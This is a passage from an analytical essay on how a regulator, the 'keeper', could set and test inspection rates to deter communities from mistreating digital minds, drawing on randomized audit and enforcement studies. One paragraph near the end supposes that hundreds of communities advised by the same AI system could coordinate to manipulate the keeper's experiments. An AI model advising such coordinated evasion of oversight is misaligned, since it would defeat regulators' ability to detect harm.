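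According to *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond 1999), the results of Harrington's scheme also depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them, and may not hold otherwise. A keeper knows little about what communities gain from mistreatment, so it could easily set the inspection rate in the target group too low.

People also respond less sharply than the theory predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students decide repeatedly whether to comply under various costs and chances of release. With the numbers above, the theory predicts that students will never comply in the ordinary group and always comply in the target group, but they complied 11% and 63% of the time, respectively. The difference is still large and in the predicted direction, and a similar experiment they cite found compliance rates of 12% and 75%.

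If a keeper can inspect every community at the threshold rate, past violations are mainly useful as information. A violation shows that the ordinary rate did not deter that community, so it makes sense to inspect it more often until there is evidence that something has changed.

### Threats in a fixed order

Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, study authorities that cannot punish everyone who deserves it. Suppose two communities would comply if punishment were certain but not if the chance were 50%, and a keeper can see all violations but punish only one per period. If both communities violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment, so both continue. The keeper then announces that it will punish community A if A violates, and will punish community B for a violation only if A complies. A therefore complies. B can foresee this and expects certain punishment if it violates,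 so it also complies, and the keeper punishes nobody.

This does not work directly for hidden mistreatment. If the keeper can inspect only one community per period, it has to use that visit to learn whether A complied, which leaves B free to violate.

An ordered threat can still help if the keeper uses a preliminary test, such as an automated scan of records, to choose where to look. Suppose the scan flags 60% of violators and 2% of compliant communities, and the keeper can thoroughly investigate 30 flagged communities per period. If all 1,000 communities violate, about 600 are flagged, so each violator has only a 3% chance of being caught and violating is worth the risk. If all comply, only about 20 are flagged, so a lone violator would be caught almost 60% of the time. Either situation can sustain itself, and a keeper that starts with widespread violations may be stuck with them.

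The inspector can escape this problem by publishing an ordered list of all the communities and promising to investigate alarms in that order. It will always reach the first 30, so they comply whatever the others do. The 31st can infer that those ahead of it will comply and cause few alarms, so it complies too, and the same reasoning applies to each community further down the list. Even the last community would be caught about 59% of the time if it mistreated digital minds.

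The method depends on a low rate of false alarms. If the scan flagged 5% of compliant communities instead of 2%, the keeper would usually run out of investigations before reaching the end, and roughly the last 300 communities could gain by violating. The method also relies on every community trusting those ahead of it to reason correctly, which is a demanding assumption when the last community has 999 others ahead of it.

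### Following suspicion

Complaints, informers and automated scans will often give the keeper some idea of who is violating the rules. The best evidence on whether to act on such suspicions is in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018), which reports an experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, separate from the one on auditors. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen set of plants, and had to assign the extra visits at random.

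These plants complied only slightly more than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. The regulator concentrated its own visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

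That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, because the regulator never stopped making visits of its own choosing. It is still evidence against purely random inspections, at least where inspectors know their plants and a few offenders do much of the harm. Catching these offenders may also deter their neighbours. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimate that one additional fine for water pollution reduces violations across a state by an average of two-thirds in the following year.

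However, a digital mind doesn't give off a visible sign such as smoke, and a community that plans to cheat can try to avoid whatever arouses suspicion. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) warns against judging enforcement before the people it targets have had time to adapt. A test for suspicious communities may seem to work very well in its first year because communities haven't yet learned how to evade it.

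A keeper's suspicion of a region can also sustain itself. Suppose that 5% of communities in each of two equally large regions break the rules, but prejudice leads the keeper to make 60 of its 100 visits in the first region. On average, it will catch three violators there and two in the second. If it then divides next year's visits in proportion to its catches, the first region will again get 60. If it instead makes every visit in the region where it caught more, the first region will soon get all 100. *Predictive Policing*, a paper on the economics of data-driven policing, notes that critics often raise this problem, which arises because the data come from earlier decisions about where to patrol. Comparing catches per visit would show that the regions have equal rates of violation, but only if inspectors chose whom to visit within each region at random.

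Finally, targeting exempts communities that look innocent. If a keeper makes all 100 of its visits among the 200 most suspicious of 1,000 communities, it will probably find more mistreatment per visit at first, but the other 800 will notice that nobody visits them.

A mixed design avoids most of these problems. Every community faces a minimum chance of random inspection, and suspicion can only add visits. The keeper should set the minimum at the threshold needed to deter a violator that has learned to avoid all suspicion. With a threshold of 10%, this takes 100 visits for 1,000 communities. If the keeper also inspects every community its scan flags, including 2% of compliant ones, the total rises to only 118. A violator that the scan flags 30% of the time then has a 37% chance of a visit, and one that evades the scan still has a 10% chance.

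A keeper that lowers the minimum because it trusts its scan would fail to deter the communities that are best at hiding mistreatment, and it should worry about those communities most. The scan alone would deter every violator if each really had a 30% chance of being flagged, but communities that hide mistreatment well are less likely to be flagged.

The random visits also show how well the targeting works. Suppose the keeper finds violations on 1% of random visits to communities that the scan did not flag. If there are 900 such communities, the keeper can infer that the scan is missing about nine violators, which it could not learn from visits to flagged communities.

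How much discretion the keeper should have over the additional visits is both a political and a statistical question. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) looks for a formal rule to divide inspections among states, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally meant to be objective. A published rule protects communities from a vindictive keeper, but they can also learn from it what to avoid. One compromise is to assign the minimum visits by the public draw, which anyone can check, and let the keeper choose a limited number of further visits for reasons it reveals only afterwards.

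### Calculating the division

If some communities would gain more from mistreatment than others, inspecting them all at the same rate wastes visits. Computer scientists have developed algorithms for dividing inspections in such cases. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) model an auditor who can check one of several targets per period and commits to a probability of checking each. A violator who knows these probabilities then attacks the target with the highest expected gain. The auditor also sets the punishment, but a harsher one makes the auditor worse off. The motivating example is a hospital where employees look at patients' records without permission and heavy fines would create a climate of fear.

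Suppose the penalty is 9 and a community has three data centres, where it could gain 6, 3 or 1 from mistreating minds. It will mistreat minds in at most one of them. The threshold formula gives inspection probabilities of 40%, 25% and 10%, which add up to 75%, so one visit per period is more than enough to deter the community. If the inspectors instead gave each data centre an equal chance of that visit, the first would have only a 33% chance of being inspected, and the community would gain 1 on average by mistreating minds there.

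If they can make only one visit every two periods, full deterrence is impossible. The best they can do is to hold down the most the community can gain anywhere:

| Data centre | Gain if not caught | Rate for full deterrence | Best rate with half a visit per period | Average gain from violating at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 40% | 33% | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 25% | 17% | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

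The third data centre gets no visits because the community cannot gain more than 1 there even without them. Blocki and colleagues prove that in their solutions, every target that receives inspections is generally exactly as attractive to the violator as the one it chooses. Finding the solution is harder when the auditor also chooses the punishment, because the best combination can lie anywhere in the range. Their algorithm can still get as close to the best combination as the auditor wants in a reasonable time.

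A follow-up paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows for several inspectors who cannot all check everything. For instance, a manager may be able to audit only her own staff, and a finance specialist only financial violations. The simplest method tries many possible punishments and, for each, solves the easier problem of dividing the inspections. Restrictions on what each inspector can check sometimes matter more to a keeper than its total budget. If only two inspectors understand the hardware that 40 communities use, and each can make one visit per period, those communities face an average inspection rate of at most 5% per period, however many other inspectors the keeper employs.

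These models have one violator choosing among targets, whereas a keeper has many communities that decide independently, so a visit to one does not deter mistreatment in another. With too few inspectors, the keeper should calculate a threshold for each community and begin with those where a visit protects the most minds. A community with ten million minds and a threshold of 20% comes before one with a million minds and a threshold of 10%, because one visit per period can cover five communities of the first kind, protecting 50 million minds, or ten of the second, protecting ten million.

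The calculation becomes much harder if violators can combine several methods and the number of inspections is fixed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that dividing audits among overlapping ways of cheating is then NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast for large cases. The problem becomes easy again if the auditor can buy as many inspections as it wants at a fixed price each. A keeper could therefore benefit from hiring extra inspectors as needed instead of working within a fixed quota.

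Precise solutions are only as good as the estimates behind them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives efficient audit policies for a related problem, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open question. For digital minds, the detection rate is probably the keeper's least certain estimate. If the keeper doubts its estimates, it should raise the low inspection rates before fine-tuning the high ones, because inspections can't deter mistreatment in a community that the algorithm has wrongly given a rate of zero.

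## Checking whether inspections deter

A keeper could follow every step so far and still be wrong about what communities gain, what they fear or what its inspectors can recognise. If its inspection rates are too low, digital minds will suffer and nobody will complain, so the keeper has to look for evidence itself. Its best source is the random visits it already makes. Unlike visits prompted by suspicion, these sample good and bad communities in roughly their true proportions, provided the draw is fair.

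### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that inspectors check n minds at random, always recognise mistreatment, and find none. If communities mistreat a share p of all minds, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest share that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

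p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean checks, the keeper can say with 95% confidence that communities mistreat no more than 0.1% of minds. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. In reverse, it gives about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of a million victims among a billion minds.

The 95% means that if the true share were above 0.1%, fewer than one sample in 20 would show no mistreatment. The chance that the share is below 0.1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common mistreatment seemed before the inspections.

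A limit of 0.1% may still allow a great deal of suffering, since among a billion minds it means up to a million victims. Lowering the limit to 1,000 victims would take three million clean checks. The limit also covers only the machines on the keeper's list.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n if inspectors find one case, 6.3/n if they find two and 7.8/n if they find three. Three cases in 3,000 checks give a best estimate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.26%.

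These formulas treat every check as independent, but the same people are usually in charge of all the minds in a community. Suppose inspectors visit 100 communities and check 30 minds in each. If violating communities mistreat all their minds, the first check in each community is as informative as all 30, so the 3,000 checks count as only 100. A clean result then shows that no more than about 3% of communities are violating. To lower that figure, inspectors would have to visit more communities rather than check more minds on each visit.

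### Findings that fall for the wrong reason

Inspectors who recognise mistreatment only with probability λ will find it in a share λp of their checks, so the limit after a clean sample becomes 3/(λn):

| Detection rate per check (λ) | Limit after 3,000 clean checks | Possible victims among a billion minds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 million |
| 10% | 1% | 10 million |
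| 1% | 10% | 100 million |

If the test might not work at all, no number of clean checks sets any limit.

Planted violations, which help keep inspectors diligent, also provide an estimate of λ. If inspectors find 40 out of 50, λ is probably around 80%, and the keeper can be 95% confident that it is at least 68%. Using 68%, 3,000 clean checks put an upper limit of about 0.15% on the share of mistreated minds. The limits on λ and on this share each have a 5% risk of being wrong, so the keeper can be only 90% confident in the result. The estimate of λ is valid only for violations that resemble the planted ones.

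False alarms cause the opposite error. If inspectors report mistreatment in 5.6% of 3,000 checks, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, the estimated share of mistreated minds is (0.056 − 0.05)/(0.6 − 0.05), or 1.1%. Chance alone could move this estimate by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give a negative share. When violations are rare, the keeper should count only cases that a closer investigation has confirmed.

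A fall in findings is also hard to interpret. If inspectors found violations on 3% of random visits last year and 1.5% this year, the number of violators may have halved, or communities may be mistreating as many minds as before and hiding it twice as well. To check for better concealment, the keeper can plant violations hidden with the latest methods and see whether inspectors now miss more of them. A second measure that violators have not prepared for would be better still.

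In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) built such a measure to study theft from village road projects in Indonesia. After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also had four short test roads built honestly, to find out how much material is lost in normal construction. Nobody told the villagers about the survey until the surveyors came, and the government's auditors never saw its results.

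The keeper could seal a random sample of digital minds' stored states every year and examine them later with tests that did not exist when the operators stored them. If the same new test finds fewer victims in recent states than in old ones, it is harder to attribute the difference to communities learning to fool that test.

### Varying the inspection rate on purpose

Even a real fall in violations may have nothing to do with inspections. Cheaper computing power, for example, could make decent conditions less expensive and so give communities less reason to cheat. To measure the effect of inspections, the keeper has to choose some communities at random and inspect them more often than the others.

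Suppose the keeper believes the deterrence threshold is 10%. It could use the public draw to split 1,000 communities in half, and announce an inspection rate of 12% for one half and 20% for the other. If violations are less common at 20%, the keeper has underestimated the inspection rate needed to deter some communities.

As when comparing regions, it should compare violations found per visit, because inspectors find more violations when they make more visits, even if the communities in both halves behave equally well.

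Experiments like this are slow when violations are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 4% and 2% at the 5% significance level, the keeper needs about 1,140 visits to each half. The half with the lower inspection rate, at 60 visits per period, would take 19 periods. If inspectors notice only half of all violations, each half needs about 2,300 visits. If nobody violates at either inspection rate, the keeper learns that both rates are high enough, but not how far it could safely lower them.

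Inspecting some communities well below the supposed threshold would give a clearer answer, but it would put the minds in those communities at greater risk of mistreatment. A keeper could avoid this by experimenting with rules that can be broken without immediately harming anyone, such as a duty to service the recording devices on time. If it hires more inspectors but can't raise the rate everywhere at once, it can also draw lots for which communities get the higher rate first, without inspecting any community less than before.

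The keeper also needs to separate the effect of a visit from the effect of a higher chance of a visit. A visit can change the inspected community by removing the culprits, teaching managers the rules or frightening them. The chance of a visit can change even communities that inspectors never reach. The threshold formula describes only this second effect.

When inspections are drawn independently at a known rate, a past visit should not affect how a community behaves. If recently visited communities behave better than others with the same announced rate, they may have been unsure how often inspectors come or what happens to violators. Because the draw is random, the keeper can make this comparison without extra visits.

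### The effect of having been inspected

Governments have run several experiments of this kind, mostly on tax, corruption and workplace safety. They assigned inspections at random because simply comparing inspected and uninspected sites can mislead badly. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, one American federal programme sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. These workplaces may remain more dangerous than others even if the inspections help a lot. Some may also have had high injury rates only through bad luck, and their injuries would then fall without any inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that statistical corrections for such differences can still leave the results highly inaccurate.

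California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told the US Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.

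All of these workplaces had been eligible for the same draw, so the 9% is the effect of being inspected. If the possibility of an inspection made both the inspected and uninspected workplaces safer, the comparison would not show it. Injuries are a much better measure than a keeper is likely to have, since an injured worker can file a claim.

Brazil provides a larger test. From 2003, the federal government held public lotteries to choose municipalities whose use of federal funds it would audit. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Those audited before had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but no clear difference in ordinary mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

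A municipality could not be drawn again until several lotteries had passed, so mayors who calculated carefully might have felt safer just after an audit. Avis and colleagues explain the improvement by mayors' uncertainty, since mayors had to guess the risk and an audit made it seem higher. The average chance of selection was 1.3% per lottery, but the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year with the federal budget. Over a mayor's term, the chance of an audit ranged from 8.6% in one state to 26.4% in another.

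News of audits in other municipalities had a similar effect. If a municipality had an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced its own corruption by 7.5%. With local television the reduction was 10.4%, and without local media there was no detectable effect. Publicity can therefore let one audit influence several communities. But this effect depends on mayors misjudging their risk of an audit, and some overestimate it. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality news of its neighbours' audits, corruption fell only modestly, because those mayors would learn that the risk was lower than they had thought.

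The Brazilian measure comes from the auditors' own reports, so, unlike Olken's, it could make an experienced mayor who had merely learned to hide theft appear more honest. Avis and colleagues tested this explanation and found no support for it. They also found that an audit made later legal action against corruption 20% more likely, which gave mayors a reason to be afraid. In their model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption.

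### The effect of a higher chance of inspection

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish experiment in which the tax authority selected more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half, and left the rest unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The past audits and the letters each led people to declare more self-reported income, and letters that threatened a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect.

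Neither of them changed the amount of income that employers and banks report to the authority, where there was hardly any evasion to begin with. If a Dane leaves his salary off his tax return, the return contradicts a record he does not control, so the authority hardly needs an audit to catch him. Similarly, a keeper might achieve more with recording devices owned by someone other than the community than with a large increase in visits.

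Olken's experiment is the clearest test of whether the threat of an audit deters. The Indonesian audit agency told 283 villages, before they began building their roads, that it would certainly audit them. Another 325 villages had the usual chance of being audited, about 4%. In those villages, 27.7% of spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken compared several methods of estimation and puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though one method gives less than five.

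The agency made the threat believable by auditing one village in each subdistrict during construction. These villages did no better than the others that expected an audit, and the final audits came after the engineers had measured the roads. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the expectation of an audit rather than from corrections the auditors made.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit, so the expected penalty was evidently too small to deter some officials. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most findings concerned procedures, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could embarrass a village head or lose him an election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years,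 the estimates suggest that an expected audit reduced the missing share to about 6%.

Officials also adapted to what the auditors could check. Even without the threat of an audit, they stole by overstating quantities rather than prices, presumably because anyone can look up the price of sand. When an audit was certain, they hired more relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Olken notes that hiring family can be innocent, but the extra hiring may have been a substitute for stealing. A keeper that measures only the violations its inspectors look for could miss this kind of change.

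*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) describes an experiment with Brazil's federal audit agency that tested inspection rates closer to those a keeper might use. In May 2009, the agency drew 120 municipalities and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised each one's annual risk of being audited from about 5% to 25%. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

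The same increase in risk had no measurable effect on public health services, although many residents complained that clinics were closed when they should have been open or that they could not see a doctor. Litschig and Zamboni suggest two reasons. Health workers risked at most their jobs, while officials who rigged purchases could be fined or imprisoned. Purchases also leave documents, whereas clinic staff can deny a patient's account of when the clinic was open.

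This difference matters for a welfare floor. A rule against specific acts resembles purchasing if operators must record what they do. A rule that minds must be content resembles health care, because the evidence would often be a mind's account of its own life against the operator's denial. The Brazilian results suggest that raising the inspection rate from 5% to 25% might have a substantial effect in the first case and none in the second.

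The additional risk also had no effect in a cash programme for poor families, but in that case probably because people already obeyed the rules. Neighbours and local officials can see roughly how much a family earns and how many children it has. A keeper that finds no effect should therefore check how common violations were before deciding what to do. It may be able to make fewer visits if violations were already rare, but if they were common, more visits of the same kind would be wasted until it improved its tests or penalties.

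Some deterrent effects wear off. Litschig and Zamboni describe an Indian scheme in which an outside organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Attendance improved at first, but administrators undermined the scheme, and after 18 months it had no effect. In Puerto Rico, publishing municipalities' audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67% in the short term, but at later audits those municipalities were no less corrupt than others. A one-year experiment would have missed both declines, so the keeper should continue to measure long after the first encouraging result.

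Inspections may also weaken other safeguards. Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor their officials, by inviting them to meetings about the accounts and handing out anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that it worked well in villages that were not expecting an audit, but had no effect where one was planned. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. A similar response would be a serious problem for a keeper that depends on informers to find hidden data centres, so the keeper should check whether communities with more inspections produce fewer reports from insiders.

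### Animals, which cannot complain either

Laboratory animals, unlike taxpayers and road builders, resemble the victims of mistreatment in important ways. They cannot report what happens to them, they live on private premises, and the people who may harm them write the records. Laws also set minimum rates for inspecting the facilities that use them. The European Union's 2010 directive on animals used for science requires member states to inspect at least a third of the establishments that use animals, and all of those with primates, every year. An "appropriate proportion" of these inspections must be unannounced, but the directive does not specify a figure. The US Animal Welfare Act requires at least one inspection a year of each research facility it covers.

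These rates are high compared with most of the thresholds calculated for digital minds. If inspectors found every violation, a rate of one third a year would deter an establishment whose penalty was twice its annual gain. If they found 30% of violations, the penalty would have to be nine times the gain. Whether the European rate is enough depends mainly on the share of violations inspectors find and the size of the penalty relative to the gain, which the law on inspection frequency does not set.

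The detection rate must vary enormously with the kind of violation. An inspector can find that a cage is too small on any day of the year. But if a worker beats an animal on one day, an inspector who comes on one random day a year has about a 1 in 365 chance of being there that day, and the worker is unlikely to do it in front of him. Frequent inspections may therefore enforce decent housing but have almost no effect on cruelty.

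Undercover investigations can reveal such acts, but the organisations that run them have their own aims. In 2021 an investigator for PETA, which campaigns against all experiments on animals, took a job at a company in Virginia that bred beagles for laboratories. Starting that summer, government inspectors also recorded dozens of violations there. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2022, about 4,000 dogs went to new homes, and the company pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act.

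Here the inspectors found violations, but it took about a year from their first serious findings to remove the dogs. The case cannot show how common such treatment is, because campaigners choose sites where they expect to find abuse and publish their footage when they find it. Even if every video is accurate, the share of bad sites is probably higher among those investigated than in the industry as a whole.

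A keeper could remove this bias by choosing at random where to place undercover staff. If insiders at 50 randomly chosen data centres saw mistreatment at ten of them, and ordinary inspectors had reported it at two of those ten, the keeper could estimate both the violation rate and the detection rate. Insiders would miss some violations too, and they couldn't be placed in data centres that a community runs without staff. But while people still work there, this may be the best way to learn what happens between visits.

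The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up most laboratory mammals, as well as farm animals kept for food. Even a perfect compliance rate under the act would therefore not show how most animals kept for research or food are treated. A keeper's figures would have the same defect if communities could avoid inspection by declaring that a program was not a mind.

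### Why the results may not carry over

Every experiment described here studied people who could change their behaviour only slowly. A village official who wants to steal sand must arrange it with suppliers and drivers, and his method does not help an official in another province. A community that invents a way to hide mistreatment could sell it as a program to hundreds of others in an afternoon. The detection rate could then fall everywhere at once, and a rate measured with last month's planted violations would be out of date. The keeper would have to plant new violations continually and replace its measurements much sooner than a tax office would.

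Fast copying can also quickly make a rule-of-three estimate out of date. Suppose 3,000 clean checks in January put an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of a billion minds that are mistreated. If one community adds nine billion copies of a mistreated mind in February, 90% of all minds are victims, even though the January estimate was correct. Drawing each sample from the machines running at the time of the check would let the next sample include the new minds, but this helps only if the keeper samples often.

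Communities may also calculate much better than Brazilian mayors. If a community's AI advisers can work out the inspection rate from published visits, it will respond to that rate and the penalty, as the threshold formula assumes, and not to news of a neighbour's inspection or to a past inspection. The keeper could not then count on the 8% reduction that followed audits in Brazil. Violations might hardly change as the keeper reduced the rate from 30% to 12%, then rise sharply just below 10%. The keeper could not predict that rise from a smooth trend fitted to the higher rates.

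Communities that calculate well could also manipulate the experiment. If they know that the keeper will lower inspection rates everywhere once a low rate appears to work, those in the low-rate group may behave well until that happens. A single community has little reason to do this, because its own behaviour barely changes the result, but several hundred that take advice from the same AI system might act together. The keeper can limit this manipulation by varying the rates permanently and never announcing when it will stop looking at the results.

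Finally, the keeper would start with no record of past violations. The Brazilian agency had years of audit reports, and American safety inspectors can consult injury records. The first inspectors of digital minds would not know how often communities break the floor or what most violations look like, and would have to practise on invented examples.

It therefore makes sense to start with an inspection rate based on cautious guesses and lower it for a small random group. Suppose the keeper starts at 40% and lowers the rate to 30% for 100 of its communities. If the new rate deters nobody, all 100 will violate. Inspectors who detect 30% of the violations in the communities they inspect will then catch about nine violators in the first period, and the keeper can reverse the change at once. If only five of the 100 start to violate, inspectors will catch about one every two periods, and it could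 take the keeper years to be sure that the lower rate caused the violations.
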